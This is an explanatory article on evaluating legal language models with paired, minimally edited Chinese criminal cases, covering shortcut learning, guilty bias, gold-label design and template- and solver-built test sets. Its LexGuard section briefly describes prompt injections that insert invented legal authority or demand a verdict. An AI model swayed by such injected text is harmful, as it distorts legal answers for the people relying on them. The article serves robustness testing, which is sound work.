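# Testing legal language models with controlled changes: edited criminal cases, prompt injections and groups of confusable statutes

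## What a controlled perturbation set is

A controlled perturbation set is a collection of paired cases for testing how well a language model applies the law. To make each pair, the set's builder takes a short criminal case with a known legal answer, changes one thing in it, and works out the correct answer for the new version. The model answers both versions, and passes if its answer changes when the correct answer changes and otherwise stays the same.

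A man who snatches a woman's handbag in the street and runs commits forcible seizure under China's criminal code, which most of these tests use, as long as the bag is worth enough. If he was carrying a knife and all the other facts stay the same, the charge is robbery. In the English text of China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), Article 267 sets a maximum of three years in prison for an ordinary forcible seizure. Its second paragraph applies Article 263, the robbery article, to anyone who does it "with weapons", which makes three years the minimum.

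A model can do very well on ordinary cases and still fail this pair. In *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?*, An, Huang and colleagues (2022) took 200 forcible-seizure cases and added either "armed with a knife" or "armed with a baton" to the facts. Either weapon should change the charge to robbery. Lawformer, a model trained on a large body of Chinese legal cases, named the right charge in 91.0% of ordinary cases, but it still predicted forcible seizure in 48% of the knife cases and 84% of the baton cases. BERT, a general-purpose language model, did so in only 14.5% of the knife cases but 88% of the baton cases. An and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised common wording and had not learned the rule about weapons.

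The score on ordinary cases is high because those cases come from the same pool of court documents as the training cases, and in that pool certain phrases go with certain charges. Lawformer, for example, associated "did not pay back money" with misappropriation of funds, even in a case where the phrase described something that happened after the investigation had begun and so had no bearing on the charge. A surface feature that predicts the answer without any legal reasoning is a *shortcut*, and shortcuts raise scores on an ordinary test because they usually work there. Few ordinary cases fall on the line between two charges, so a model can get most of those wrong without lowering its average much.

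### The terms

The *base case* is the original fact pattern. An *edit* is one deliberate change to it, and the result is the *edited case*. The two cases together make a *pair*. The *gold label* is the answer the test counts as correct, such as a charge or a set of statute articles. Each case in a pair needs its own gold label.

A *should-change edit*, such as the one involving the knife, changes the correct legal answer. A *should-not-change edit* leaves it the same. For example, the edit might make a black bag brown, reorder the facts, or add an instruction below them telling the model to acquit.

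Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, who published a set of 8,000 paired cases in May 2026, write the two requirements as equations. Let *x* be the base case, *τ* the edit, *τ(x)* the edited case and *f* the model. For a should-not-change edit the requirement is

*f(τ(x)) = f(x)*

and for a should-change edit it is

*f(τ(x)) = y<sub>τ</sub>*

where *y<sub>τ</sub>* is the new gold label. These are less alike than they look. The should-not-change equation asks only for the same answer twice, so a model that is wrong both times satisfies it. The should-change equation asks for the right answer, and a model that drops forcible seizure and lands on fraud has moved but has still failed.

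Whether an edit is a should-change or a should-not-change edit depends on what the gold label records. Suppose an edit adds that the bag-snatcher walks into a police station the next morning and confesses. He is still guilty of forcible seizure, so this is a should-not-change edit if the gold labels are charges. Chen and colleagues instead use sets of articles as gold labels. The confession adds Article 67, on surrender, to the set, so for them it is a should-change edit.

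### Why each kind of edit needs the other

A program that repeats its first answer whatever happens to the facts gets a perfect score on should-not-change edits. A program that switches its answer after any edit does well on should-change edits, and where there are only two possible answers (the charge is established or it isn't), switching is enough to be right. Each program would score very well on half of the test without any legal knowledge.

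Real models also lean in these directions. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) took 200 criminal cases and removed facts in stages until what remained no longer supported the charge. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, still found the charge established in 63% of the unsupported versions, but wrongly rejected it in only about 3% of the supported ones. For GLM-4-9B, a model of similar size, the figures were 84% and 0.25%. Tests using only cases with enough evidence would have made both models look nearly perfect. Wang and colleagues call this tendency to accept unsupported charges *guilty bias*.

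The obvious remedy is to push the model towards acquittal, and the trouble is that the push tends to hit everyone. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, compared several ways of prompting a model on guilty and innocent cases:

| Prompt | Innocent cases judged guilty | Guilty cases judged innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 29.64% | 70.36% |
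| With a list of the facts that make up the crime | 56.07% | 21.79% |
| With three legal steps to follow | 17.86% | 78.21% |
| With both the list and the steps | 53.21% | 3.93% |
| With both, plus a defence-lawyer agent | 10.71% | 33.93% |

Most of the differences in this table come from trading one error for the other. Jeong and Lee's own proposal, in the last row, does better than the plain question on both errors. Compared with the row above it, though, it convicts fewer innocent defendants but acquits many more guilty ones. Jeong and Lee also say that the lawyer agent shifts the threshold for a guilty verdict more than it improves the reasoning.

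So a test has to score both the base case and the edited case in each pair. Wang and colleagues compared their targeted method for correcting guilty bias with simply subtracting a fixed amount from the model's "guilty" score in every case. They set the amount so that both methods corrected the same number of wrongful convictions, which made them equally good on the edited cases. On the base cases, however, the fixed subtraction overturned 17.5% of the guilty verdicts that Qwen3-8B had got right, against 8.5% for the targeted method. With GLM-4-9B, the figures were 24.3% and 7.1%.

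### The task and the law behind it

Most of these tests use *legal judgment prediction*, a task in which the model reads a description of the facts and predicts what the court decided. *LJPCHECK* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a defendant named Liu who deliberately hits someone with a glass bottle and badly cuts the victim's face. The right outputs are Article 234 of the Criminal Law, the charge of intentional injury, and a sentence of three years. Naming the offence is called *charge prediction*, and naming the articles is called *statute prediction*.

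In statute prediction, a case usually has more than one correct article, because Chinese criminal law has two kinds. A *specific provision* defines an offence, such as theft (Article 264) or robbery (Article 263). A *general provision* applies across offences, such as Article 65 on repeat offenders or Article 67 on surrender. One of the court cases that Chen and colleagues use has a gold label with one specific provision and three general ones: Article 264 for the theft, Article 64 for the illegal proceeds, Article 65 for the earlier conviction and Article 67 for the surrender. The model has to predict all four articles and no others.

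To know which facts an edit should touch, one needs a theory of what makes an act a crime. The *four-element theory* says that four conditions must hold at once. An and colleagues set them out for theft:

- *Subject*: a person old enough to bear criminal responsibility, which for theft means 16.
- *Object*: the thing or interest that the law protects, here public or private property.
- *Conduct*: stealing a large amount, or stealing repeatedly.
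- *Mental state*: intent, with the purpose of unlawfully keeping the property.

If any element is missing, there is no theft. An and colleagues give the example of a bus passenger who picks up a wallet that has slipped out of a neighbour's pocket and gets off to return it, but can't find the owner. The police arrest the passenger. Three elements are present, but the passenger is innocent because they did not intend to keep the wallet. In the handbag pair, the knife changes only one element, the conduct.

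The main alternative comes from German law and has three stages. *Beyond Guilt* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge who first asks whether the conduct fits the definition of the *offence*, then whether it was *unlawful* or had a justification such as self-defence, and finally whether the person is *culpable* or was, say, too young or too mentally ill to be held responsible. The person is acquitted if the conduct doesn't fit the definition, was justified, or was not their responsibility. The paper's examples are easy to turn into edits. The code requires at least 10 cubic metres of timber for illegal logging, so cutting the amount to 3 removes the offence. In an injury case, an edit can have the victim attack first, so that self-defence may apply.

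The sources disagree on which theory Chinese judges use. Zhang and colleagues list China with Germany and Japan among the countries that apply the three stages. An and colleagues say that nearly all Chinese criminal judges reason with the four elements. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JUREX-4E*, also call that theory dominant in practice, but note a continuing debate. The debate goes back to at least 2008, when *The structure of crimes in China not to be restructured* defended the Chinese approach against scholars who wanted to import the German and Japanese one. An and Liu are probably right about current court practice, since scholars in this debate propose the three-stage theory as a reform of the four-element approach.

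The choice between the two theories makes only a limited difference to someone building a test. The knife edit is the same under both, and Liu and colleagues say that their four-element descriptions can be adapted to the three stages. However, the four-element theory has no separate element for self-defence, while the three-stage theory devotes a whole step to justifications, so a builder who works only from the four elements could easily omit self-defence edits.

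That gap would matter because the usual training data have it too. According to *Beyond Guilt*, the existing Chinese datasets for judgment prediction contain only guilty verdicts. A model trained on them gets no examples of acquittals and assigns a charge in every case. Zhang and colleagues show that DISC-Law, a Chinese legal language model, convicted one defendant who had acted in self-defence and another who was below the age of criminal responsibility.

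### Where the method comes from

The idea predates its use in law. Around 2020, language-processing researchers were worried that models did well on test data but failed on simple variations of it. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed testing a model on close neighbours of a single example *x*. Given a measure of distance *d* between texts and a small threshold *ε*, a *contrast set* around *x* is any sample of correctly labelled texts *x′* for which *d(x, x′) < ε*. The model is *consistent* on the set only if it gets every member right. A base case and its edited version form a contrast set of two.

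A month later, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed a method from software engineering, where testers give a program chosen inputs and check the outputs without looking inside it. Their version, CheckList, groups tests by the ability they measure and includes *invariance tests*, where the output should stay the same after a change to the input, and *directional tests*, where it should change in a stated direction. In one of their studies, people who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people who did not.

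Zhang and colleagues applied this approach to Chinese judgment prediction in 2024 with LJPCheck, a suite of more than 10,800 examples covering 23 abilities. They drew the abilities from the research literature and from interviews with ten people, seven of whom had a legal background. Removing the date of a fraud should not change the result, but it moved one predicted sentence from 65 months to 59. Adding a voluntary surrender should shorten a sentence, but in one traffic case the prediction rose from 12 months to 20.

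LJPCheck tested models that are now outdated, but it already had both kinds of edit. It had few edits that turn one offence into another. Its directional tests concern surrender, forgiveness by the victim and similar factors, and a model passes them if its predicted sentence changes in the right direction, by any amount. The handbag pair is stricter, because only one new charge is correct.

Later sets change other parts of the input. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a test for environmental law enforcement, keeps the facts fixed and edits the legal provision. The model should change the penalty if the new wording affects the case and otherwise keep its conclusion. This detects models that rely on the version of the rule they learned in training instead of the edited one.

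### The LexGuard paper

Chen and colleagues combine these strands, arguing that a trustworthy legal model needs "calibrated sensitivity" as well as accuracy, meaning that its answers should respond to changes that matter in law and to no others. In the survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also argue that exam results and prediction scores are not enough to judge a model for real legal work, since a correct answer can rest on bad reasoning.

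The test has three parts. The first uses edited facts and contains the 8,000 paired cases, which are built from short criminal fact patterns averaging about 135 Chinese characters. The second uses *prompt injections*, text inserted into the material a model reads and meant to steer its answer, such as an invented legal authority or a demand for a particular verdict. The injected text does not change the gold label, however strongly worded it is. The third uses *confusing-statute clusters*, groups of articles that cover similar facts but have different conditions. The model must pick the articles that apply, if any.

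Chen and colleagues built the test to assess their own system, LexGuard. In LexGuard, one language-model agent argues for the prosecution and another for the defence, and each proposes relevant facts and articles. The system also rewrites the statutes as formal conditions. A logic solver, a program that checks whether a set of such conditions can all be true at once, then rejects any article whose conditions the proposed facts don't meet.

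## Deciding which changes should alter the legal answer

The bag-snatcher's confession changes the correct articles but not the charge, so a builder has to judge each edit against one output at a time: the charge, the set of articles or the sentence. If *y<sub>o</sub>(x)* is the correct value of output *o* in case *x*, an edit *τ* is *material* to that output when

*y<sub>o</sub>(τ(x)) ≠ y<sub>o</sub>(x)*

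and immaterial when the two values are equal.

Criminal records show what goes wrong when a test ignores this. *J&H* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether misleading insertions change legal models' answers. One insertion says that the defendant had previously committed a similar crime. The paper treats this as irrelevant because, under Chinese law, past crimes "have no impact on the current criminal judgment". That is true for the paper's own task, in which the model picks one charge out of four, since a robbery ten years ago does not make today's phone theft a robbery.

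It is false for sentencing. Article 65, in China Daily's English text of the code, requires a heavier punishment for a *recidivist*, someone who received a prison sentence and, within five years of completing it, commits another crime that carries prison. Crimes of negligence and crimes committed before the age of 18 don't count. Article 74 also bars recidivists from probation, and Article 81 bars them from parole. Anyone reusing the J&H insertion to test article sets or sentences has to rewrite it first, because "had previously committed robbery" leaves open whether the man went to prison and when he got out, and Article 65 depends on both.

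A record can even determine whether an act is a crime. The code leaves many amounts to *judicial interpretations*, binding documents in which China's highest court and highest prosecution office set the figures. According to China Daily's *China raises threshold for recognizing theft* (2013), that year's interpretation on theft allows a threshold 50 percent lower for people with a record of theft. The Supreme People's Court's *SPC and SPP issue judicial interpretation clarifying criminal threshold* (2025) describes a similar rule for trade secrets. The losses or illegal gains normally have to exceed 300,000 yuan, but the threshold is 100,000 for someone penalized for the same kind of violation in the previous two years. J&H's question can't detect this effect because "not guilty" is not one of the four choices.

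### A phone taken from a shop

Suppose a 30-year-old man with no record takes a phone worth 5,000 yuan from a shop counter while the assistant is looking away. He is unarmed. Two days later the police identify him from camera footage, arrest him and return the phone to the shop. He denies everything. The charge is theft, the article set is {264}, and the range is up to three years in prison, with lesser penalties available.

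| Edit | Charge | Articles | Sentencing range | Governing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phone is worth 400 yuan | None | None | None | Article 264 and the 2013 interpretation: the value is below the threshold |
| He beats a guard who chases him and breaks the guard's arm | Robbery | 263, 269 | 3 to 10 years | Article 269: violence to escape arrest turns theft into robbery |
| He mistakes the phone for his own | None | None | None | Article 14: no intent |
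| He goes to the police and confesses before they identify him | Theft | 264, 67 | The court may go lower in the range or below it, or waive punishment if the crime is minor | Article 67: surrender |
| He left prison three years ago after a one-year sentence for assault | Theft | 264, 65 | Same range, but a heavier sentence within it and no probation | Articles 65 and 74 |
| He left school at 15 | Theft | 264 | Same | Article 4: equal application of the law |
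| It was raining | Theft | 264 | Same | No rule on theft mentions rain |
| "Took the phone" becomes "made off with the handset" | Theft | 264 | Same | The facts are the same |

The value edit depends on a figure that isn't in the code. China Daily gives 1,000 yuan as the lowest amount that counts as "large", with higher thresholds at 30,000 and 300,000. Provinces may set the first threshold as high as 3,000, so the base case uses 5,000 and the edit lowers it to 400. The interpretation that sets these thresholds is still in use. The Supreme People's Procuratorate (2026) listed it among the governing provisions in a January 2026 guiding case, a model decision for prosecutors to follow.

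At 400 yuan, the man is innocent only because the base case rules out the other grounds for theft. China Justice Observer's *What Is the Punishment for Stealing in China?* explains that Article 264 also covers repeated theft, burglary, pickpocketing and carrying a weapon to steal. If he had a knife in his pocket, he would be guilty of theft regardless of the value of what he stole.

An and colleagues edited real theft cases so that violence followed the theft. Lawformer still predicted theft in 59.5% of cases after they added that the thief had sprayed the guards with pepper, and in 33.5% after they added that he had hurt his pursuers with a switchblade. For the mistaken-ownership edit, the relevant rule is Article 14's definition of intent, which requires clear knowledge that the act will cause harm to society (Warnath Group, *China Criminal Code*, 2015). The edit has to state the mistake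 as a fact. If the man merely *claims* that he thought the phone was his, the edit instead tests whether the model accepts his claim.

Surrender and the earlier prison sentence both leave the charge unchanged and add an article, but they affect the punishment differently. Articles 62 and 63 distinguish a lighter or heavier punishment, which stays within the range for the offence, from a *mitigated* one, which goes below it. Recidivism only raises the punishment within the range, while surrender can take it below the range. The earlier prison sentence should therefore count as a should-not-change edit if a test scores only the range, but not if it scores the number of months.

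The man's denial in the base case also matters because Article 67 covers both surrender, in its first paragraph, and an ordinary truthful confession after arrest, in its third. If he had confessed when the police arrived, Article 67 would already be in the set, and changing the confession to a surrender would alter his sentence but not the article numbers.

Articles 65 and 67 both come up in Chen and colleagues' worked example for LexGuard. The defendant sold two grams of methamphetamine. The judgment records earlier administrative detentions, which are police penalties and not criminal sentences, and states that he confessed after the police arrested him. LexGuard's agents reported that he had earlier convictions and had turned himself in, and the solver then approved both articles. Article 65 does not apply on these facts, and Article 67 applies only because its third paragraph covers his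 confession after arrest. A test that scores article numbers would catch the error on Article 65 but miss the false report that he turned himself in, which could lower his sentence too far.

Outside mainland China, it is less safe to assume that editing a defendant's schooling should leave the legal answer unchanged. In a 2025 judgment on theft from a supermarket, Taiwan's Taichung District Court listed the defendant's education among the circumstances it weighed before imposing 40 days' detention. In Taiwan, then, the edit should not affect the charge but may properly affect the sentence.

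### Sorting edits by type

Chen and colleagues divide the changes that should alter the answer into four types:

- *Elements of the offence*: what the defendant did and to what, their role, the amount, the harm and its cause.
- *Mental state*: intent or negligence, knowledge, and the purpose of keeping the property.
- *Exceptions and conditions*: self-defence, attempt, surrender, recidivism and other grounds for a lighter or heavier punishment.
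- *Boundaries between statutes*: facts that separate theft from fraud, say, or robbery from extortion.

They treat changes to demographic facts, such as gender, ethnicity and wealth, and to procedural facts, such as the level of the court, as immaterial. They also include rewording, irrelevant narration, and misleading authority, such as an invented legal source or an article that doesn't apply. Their formal rule is that a fact they call extra-legal may not appear in any condition for applying an article, a clause or a penalty.

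That rule is a good one, but some of their entries break it. They list the victim's attributes as extra-legal, but the 2013 theft interpretation also allows the halved threshold when the victim is disabled. They list "prior unrelated behavior" as irrelevant, but Article 65 doesn't require the earlier crime to resemble the new one, which is why a sentence for assault counts against the phone thief. Demographic facts need the same check, because Article 72 makes probation compulsory for a defendant who is pregnant, under 18 or at least 75, if the other conditions for probation are met.

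The types are useful for thinking up edits, but a builder should decide each gold label from the case itself, because a fact that can affect the legal answer doesn't always do so. For example, cutting the phone's value from 5,000 yuan to 4,000 edits an element but doesn't change the answer. In Chen and colleagues' breakdown of their edited-fact test, only half of the 18 edits to amounts change the label. More surprisingly, 41.5% of the 65 edits to expression and 55.2% of the 29 that add noise also change it, although under the taxonomy they never should.

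The likely reason is that one record can contain several edits. Their sample record adds an intermediary, a benefit and a surrender to a bribery case, but the only change it lists in the articles is the addition of Article 67, which results from the surrender. A correct answer on that case therefore doesn't show whether the model interpreted the other two edits correctly.

### Facts on a threshold

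The value of the goods can determine guilt in China because the criminal code includes quantity in its definition of crime. Chu and Wang (2000), in *再论我国刑法中犯罪概念的定量因素*, contrast this with the usual practice elsewhere, where the legislature defines the kind of conduct and leaves questions of quantity to the courts. Lowering the value of the goods may therefore remove the offence in China but only shorten the sentence in another country, so a test builder can't translate the original and edited cases and keep their labels.

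Details that are normally harmless can change the legal answer when a value is near the threshold. Suppose a man steals a phone worth 700 yuan in a province where the threshold is 1,000 yuan. Adding rain to the facts makes no difference, but adding a flood that wrecked the town the day before may make him guilty, because the threshold can also be halved, to 500 yuan, for thefts in places hit by a disaster. Test builders who aren't testing the threshold itself should keep their values well away from it.

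Some cases involving more than one amount have no settled legal answer. Hao and Ma (2015), in *A Discussion on the Issue of Amount Accumulation of Two Theft*, point out that the 2013 interpretation doesn't specify whether to add two thefts together when deciding if the amount is large. A man who steals 600 yuan twice is over the threshold if the thefts are added and under it if they aren't. The builder should leave such a case out of the test unless they can find an authority that settles the point.

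### Doctrine, silence and overlap

Lawyers also disagree about what theft protects. Suppose the man takes the phone without permission but leaves its full price on the counter. *财产损害与盗窃罪认定* (2025), a Chinese law-journal article on property loss and theft, discusses this situation. On a strict ownership theory, he has still violated the shop's ownership, but critics object that convicting him would make the offence too broad. They also object that the theory is too narrow in other cases, because nobody can lawfully own illegal drugs and a person who steals them from a dealer would therefore go free. A test of legal knowledge shouldn't mark either answer wrong in the phone case. The builder can drop the case, or accept both answers and leave it out of any count that requires a definite change.

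The right answer is harder to decide when a case contains no information about an element. An and colleagues deleted every sentence about one element and expected the model to answer "innocent", because the prosecution has to establish all four elements. When they removed the sentences about the subject, Lawformer kept its original charge 92.4% of the time. They count this as a failure to presume innocence. Chen and colleagues do nearly the opposite. In their table of facts for drug trafficking, they assume that a defendant is at least 18 unless the case gives an age.

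An and colleagues are right about trials, but a case summary leaves out many facts that nobody disputed. If the phone case gave no age, most readers would assume the man was an adult. Stating that he is 15, below the minimum age of 16 for theft, therefore tests the age condition better than deleting his age. Deletion works if the model may answer "not enough information" and that answer is the gold label. The test must then penalize abstaining on the complete version, or a model could pass by always abstaining.

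Overlapping offences cause a smaller problem, often just one of notation. Article 269 requires the violent phone thief to be convicted and punished under Article 263, so one careful labeller may write {263, 269} and another {263}. The test should accept both, or fix a convention and give it to the model. Where two rules both apply, LexGuard gives priority to the more specific one. Rule A is more specific than rule B if A's conditions imply B's but not the reverse. This ranks two offences when one is a special case of the other, but not when each has a condition the other lacks. If the man asks to borrow a display phone for a call and then slips away with it, he has used both deception and stealth, and lawyers can argue for theft or for fraud. If a prompt states that exactly one charge is correct, as J&H's does, it shouldn't offer both.

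### Labels that go out of date

A change in the law can make a gold label wrong even if the case stays the same. Before 2013, a theft of 700 yuan was over the 500-yuan threshold set in 1998. An interpretation issued in 2013 raised the threshold, so a theft of that amount is now usually not a crime. It also changed the definition of "multiple thefts" from three burglaries or pickpocketings in one year to three thefts of any kind in two years, which now covers some defendants the old definition excluded. *Corruption threshold raised by new judicial interpretation* (Cao, 2016) reports that the ordinary threshold for bribery and embezzlement rose from 5,000 to 30,000 yuan.

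Relabelling every case under current law can make some labels wrong. In 2024, the Taichung court judged a man who had stolen a box of cognac before Taiwan raised its maximum fine for theft in 2019. The new law was no more favourable to him, so the court applied the old one. Mainland law follows a similar principle in Article 12. Hu and colleagues updated J&H's charges to the latest criminal law, which makes sense if the question is what the facts would amount to today. But if the facts include an old date, a model that applies the law of that date may be correct and still be marked wrong. The builder can avoid this by giving the date of the act and recording which version of the code and the interpretations the label assumes. If a pair falls between two versions, the builder should send it back to a lawyer or remove it from the set.

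### Whether one gold label is enough

Much of criminal law is *open-textured*, meaning that its words don't settle in advance every case they might cover. Under Article 13, for example, an act is not a crime if the circumstances are "clearly minor" and the harm is not great, but no list of facts fully defines "clearly minor".

There is still a good case for single labels. A court can't return two verdicts, and Article 3 of the code, in China Daily's text, allows a conviction only for an act that the law explicitly makes a crime. Paired tests also need definite answers, because if both "theft" and "no crime" are acceptable before and after an edit, a model can pass while ignoring the edit.

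In some official cases, however, the outcome differs from what the legal wording suggests. The Supreme People's Procuratorate's guiding case from January 2026 concerns a suspect, Zhu, whose conduct met the definition of "multiple thefts". The police contested the prosecutors' refusal to approve an arrest. The published rule is that repeated thefts are not a crime if a comprehensive assessment of the harm, the conduct and the offender's culpability shows that they don't deserve punishment. Before that decision, someone building a test could have defended either label for Zhu's case. The decision gives an authoritative answer for facts like Zhu's, but that answer might change if the stolen goods were worth somewhat more, and nobody can say exactly how much more. Chen and colleagues concede that their system has the same difficulty, since it treats each rule as having one fixed reading and can't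 fully capture provisions that are deliberately ambiguous.

Single labels seem right for charges and article sets when the facts clearly fall under a rule, as in the phone table. Where the answer depends on a standard like "clearly minor", a single label needs a legal authority that addresses very similar facts. Without one, the case belongs in a separate group where any defensible answer counts as correct. Dropping all such cases would make the scores cleaner but would also leave out much of what judges find difficult.

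Exact criminal sentences are the worst candidates for a single label. *量刑确定性的实证研究* (Hu Changming, Ma Tiefeng and Zhao Xun, 2023) analysed theft sentences and found that judges broadly follow the legal factors, but that the defendant's identity and the judge's background also have significant effects. A label copied from a judgment includes those effects, so a model that properly ignores them can look inaccurate. *量刑指导意见的司法实践与重构* (Peng) found that mitigating circumstances change prison terms for theft less than aggravating ones do, so a test builder can't calculate the new sentence by adding or subtracting a standard number of months. Article 67 allows a lighter sentence for the phone thief who surrenders but doesn't require one, so the defensible label is that the sentence may be lower, and a model that leaves it unchanged is not necessarily wrong.

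## Writing the edited cases

Once the builder has decided that a knife turns a forcible seizure into a robbery, they need a version of the case with a knife. A person can add it to a real court record, or a template can include a slot for it. A program can assemble the whole case from a list of facts and compute the answer. A language model can also rewrite the case. These methods differ in how closely the cases resemble real ones, how many the builder can produce, and how reliable the labels are.

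| Method | Realism | Scale | Certainty of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | High, because the rest of the case is a real record | Hundreds of cases, or more with a stock phrase | High if a lawyer has checked that the new fact has the same effect in every case |
| Template | Low, because the cases are short and alike | Thousands | High for a single edit, lower when one record combines several |
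| Program with a solver | Low to moderate | Almost unlimited | Very high, but only for rules that the program can encode |
| Language model | High in style | Thousands | Low until a lawyer has checked the result |

### By hand

The handbag cases come from a larger experiment by An and colleagues on three pairs of charges. For each pair, they picked 200 real cases at random and added a legal fact that should change the charge. They worded the fact in two ways, one common and one uncommon, which made 1,200 edited cases. In the third pair, the charge depends on where a fatal accident happened, since the traffic-accident offence covers accidents on public roads and a death elsewhere is negligent homicide.

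The table shows how often three of the five models kept the old charge, so a lower rate is better. FewShot is an older model that predicts ten legal attributes of a case along with the charge.

| Correct change of charge | Added fact | FewShot | BERT | Lawformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcible seizure to robbery | Armed with a knife (common) | 91.0% | 14.5% | 48.0% |
| | Armed with a baton (uncommon) | 93.5% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
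| Theft to robbery | Hurt pursuers with a switchblade (common) | 83.5% | 26.0% | 33.5% |
| | Sprayed guards with pepper (uncommon) | 87.5% | 88.0% | 59.5% |
| Traffic accident to negligent homicide | On a road closed for construction (common) | 84.0% | 79.5% | 97.5% |
| | On a road where the sewer was under repair (uncommon) | 87.5% | 96.0% | 98.0% |

A test with only the knife phrase would have made BERT look fairly competent. The 200 cases are the same and both phrases state the same legal fact, so a model that had learned the rule about weapons would respond to both about equally often. BERT's gap of 73.5 percentage points therefore comes from the wording.

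FewShot fails differently. It has almost no gap because it does not respond to the weapon, however the case describes it. An and colleagues put this down to its attributes being too coarse. There are ten for more than 200 charges, and none concerns whether a road is public. The second wording therefore separates a model that has learned a phrase from one that has learned nothing about the fact. A model that responds to both wordings may have learned the rule, or both phrases may have appeared in its training data. Testing a third, rarer weapon would help to tell which.

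This only works if the two wordings are legally equivalent. A knife and a baton are nearly equivalent. The two roads are less clearly so, because a road closed for construction is closed to traffic, but one where workers are repairing the sewer may still be partly open. If it is, the old charge could be right, and some of the answers in BERT's 96% may not be errors.

Editing real records makes for a good test because the model has to find the new fact among everything else a court wrote down, but the editing is laborious. Inserting a stock phrase is easy, whereas deleting an element means finding every sentence that bears on it. For their deletion test, An and colleagues paid two law graduates to label each sentence in 685 cases. The graduates' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so even trained readers often disagreed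 about which sentence described which element. The paper names the need for expert annotation as an obstacle to extending the method to other legal theories.

### From templates

A template replaces the real record with a fixed story that has slots. A bribery template might read "[briber], through [intermediary], gave [official] [amount] yuan in return for [benefit]". The builder works out how the law applies once for each template and each slot, and can then produce a case for every way of filling the slots.

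Chen and colleagues built their 8,000 pairs in this way, from families of templates for crimes such as bribery, drug crime, traffic accidents and property crime. They documented the pairs well, and in more detail than most builders do. Each record contains both versions of the case, with the correct articles for each suspect. It also includes the template's name, the rules that produced the edit, the categories those rules belong to, and whether the set of articles should change and why.

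The cases are much simpler than real ones, averaging about 135 characters and 1.65 articles. The court records in LeCaRDv2, one of the two collections that Chen and colleagues use for their ordinary accuracy tests, average 889.17 characters and 4.53 articles. A surrender is hard to miss in the shorter cases, and a model that handles it there might still overlook it in a longer judgment.

A more serious problem is that some records bundle several edits. The bribery case (record C1_P1), for example, adds an intermediary, a benefit and a surrender. If a model gets the articles wrong there, nobody can tell which of the three additions caused the error.

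Bundling also makes it hard to interpret the scores that Chen and colleagues give for LexGuard by category of edit. A score of 100 means that the predicted articles match the gold label, with general and specific provisions scored separately:

| Category of edit | Instances | Label changes | General provisions | Specific provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | 98 | 69.4% | 83.9 | 80.9 |
| Expression | 65 | 41.5% | 88.2 | 78.1 |
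| General provisions | 49 | 75.5% | 85.5 | 81.0 |
| Noise | 29 | 55.2% | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| Mental state and role | 24 | 29.2% | 91.2 | 51.2 |
| Amount | 18 | 50.0% | 93.5 | 62.5 |
| Consequence | 13 | 92.3% | 88.5 | 59.0 |

In the noise category, the label changes in 16 of the 29 instances. A model that ignored all the noise and kept its first answer would be wrong in all 16. A low score in this category could mean that irrelevant text distracts the model or that the model overlooks a defendant's surrender, and these problems need different fixes.

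The problem also affects a second measure that Chen and colleagues report, "bias magnitude", which is how far the scores for other kinds of edit depart from the scores for expression and noise edits. The measure is sensible if expression and noise edits are legally irrelevant, because their scores then show how the model performs when nothing important has changed. But so many of these edits come with changed labels that they can't serve as that baseline.

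On the edited cases as a whole, the results were:

| System, all using GPT-5.2 | Overall score | Exactly the right set of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.7235 | 0.6911 |
| Prompt with explicit legal reasoning steps | 0.7341 | 0.7076 |
| Prompt with worked examples | 0.7360 | 0.7361 |
| LexGuard | 0.8101 | 0.7702 |

The overall score averages the match for general and specific provisions. GPT-5.2 gained only about one point with the reasoning prompt, even though the prompt instructed it to compare the base case with the edited case and check whether the difference mattered in law. LexGuard gained almost nine points, so its agents and solver seem to help with this kind of case.

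The number of cases behind these figures is less clear. The breakdown covers 296 instances, under 4% of the 8,000 pairs, and a record like C1_P1 belongs to two categories, so the number of distinct pairs may be even smaller. LexGuard returned a usable answer for 261 of the 296, and the scores leave out the other 35. The weighted average of the breakdown is 80.9, almost the same as the headline score of 81.0, so the headline score probably comes from these few hundred instances too.

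After edits to mental state and role, LexGuard scores 91.2 on general provisions but only 51.2 on the specific provisions, which determine the offence. Edits to amounts and consequences produce the same pattern. Each of these rows in the breakdown is based on 20 answers or fewer, so the exact figures could easily change, but a builder should report the two kinds of provision separately because the average hides the gap.

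Each record lists its rules, so anyone who reuses the 8,000 pairs can easily avoid much of the trouble by keeping only the records with a single rule. They can then count how many remain.

### By program

Even with a template, a person has to work out how each edit affects the label, although a program can do this in some areas of law.

A person who files for bankruptcy in the United States can keep some property from creditors. Each *exemption* protects one category of property up to a limit, such as $4,450 in a motor vehicle. In *OpenExempt*, Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) published a program that generates bankruptcy cases and computes the answers under federal law and the laws of five states. Experts first labelled more than 500 assets with every exemption that applies and encoded the statutes as limits and conditions.

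The program generates each case by sampling a debtor or a married couple, a filing date, a history of addresses and a list of assets. A solver then searches the lawful ways of assigning exemptions to assets and picks the one that leaves the least property unprotected. Several assets can qualify for the same limited exemption, so raising the value of a car may change which exemption is best for the furniture. A person relabelling the case by hand could easily miss that change.

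The program writes the edited cases from templates. A language model proposed different ways of saying, for example, that someone owns a thing, and a legal professional screened the phrasings before they became templates. Servantez and colleagues decided against having a language model write the cases directly because such models often introduce small ambiguities or accidentally change a material fact.

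To keep its answers certain, the benchmark leaves out exemptions for property that is "reasonably necessary", cuts or fills in references to other statutes, and drops any provision that the encoding can't express. A criminal-law version could include ages, dates, amounts and prior sentences, but not Article 13's "clearly minor" circumstances. Such a program could also overrate a system like LexGuard, which has its own solver. If the test and the system use the same encoded statutes, they will share any mistakes in the encoding, and the test will mark the resulting wrong answers as correct.

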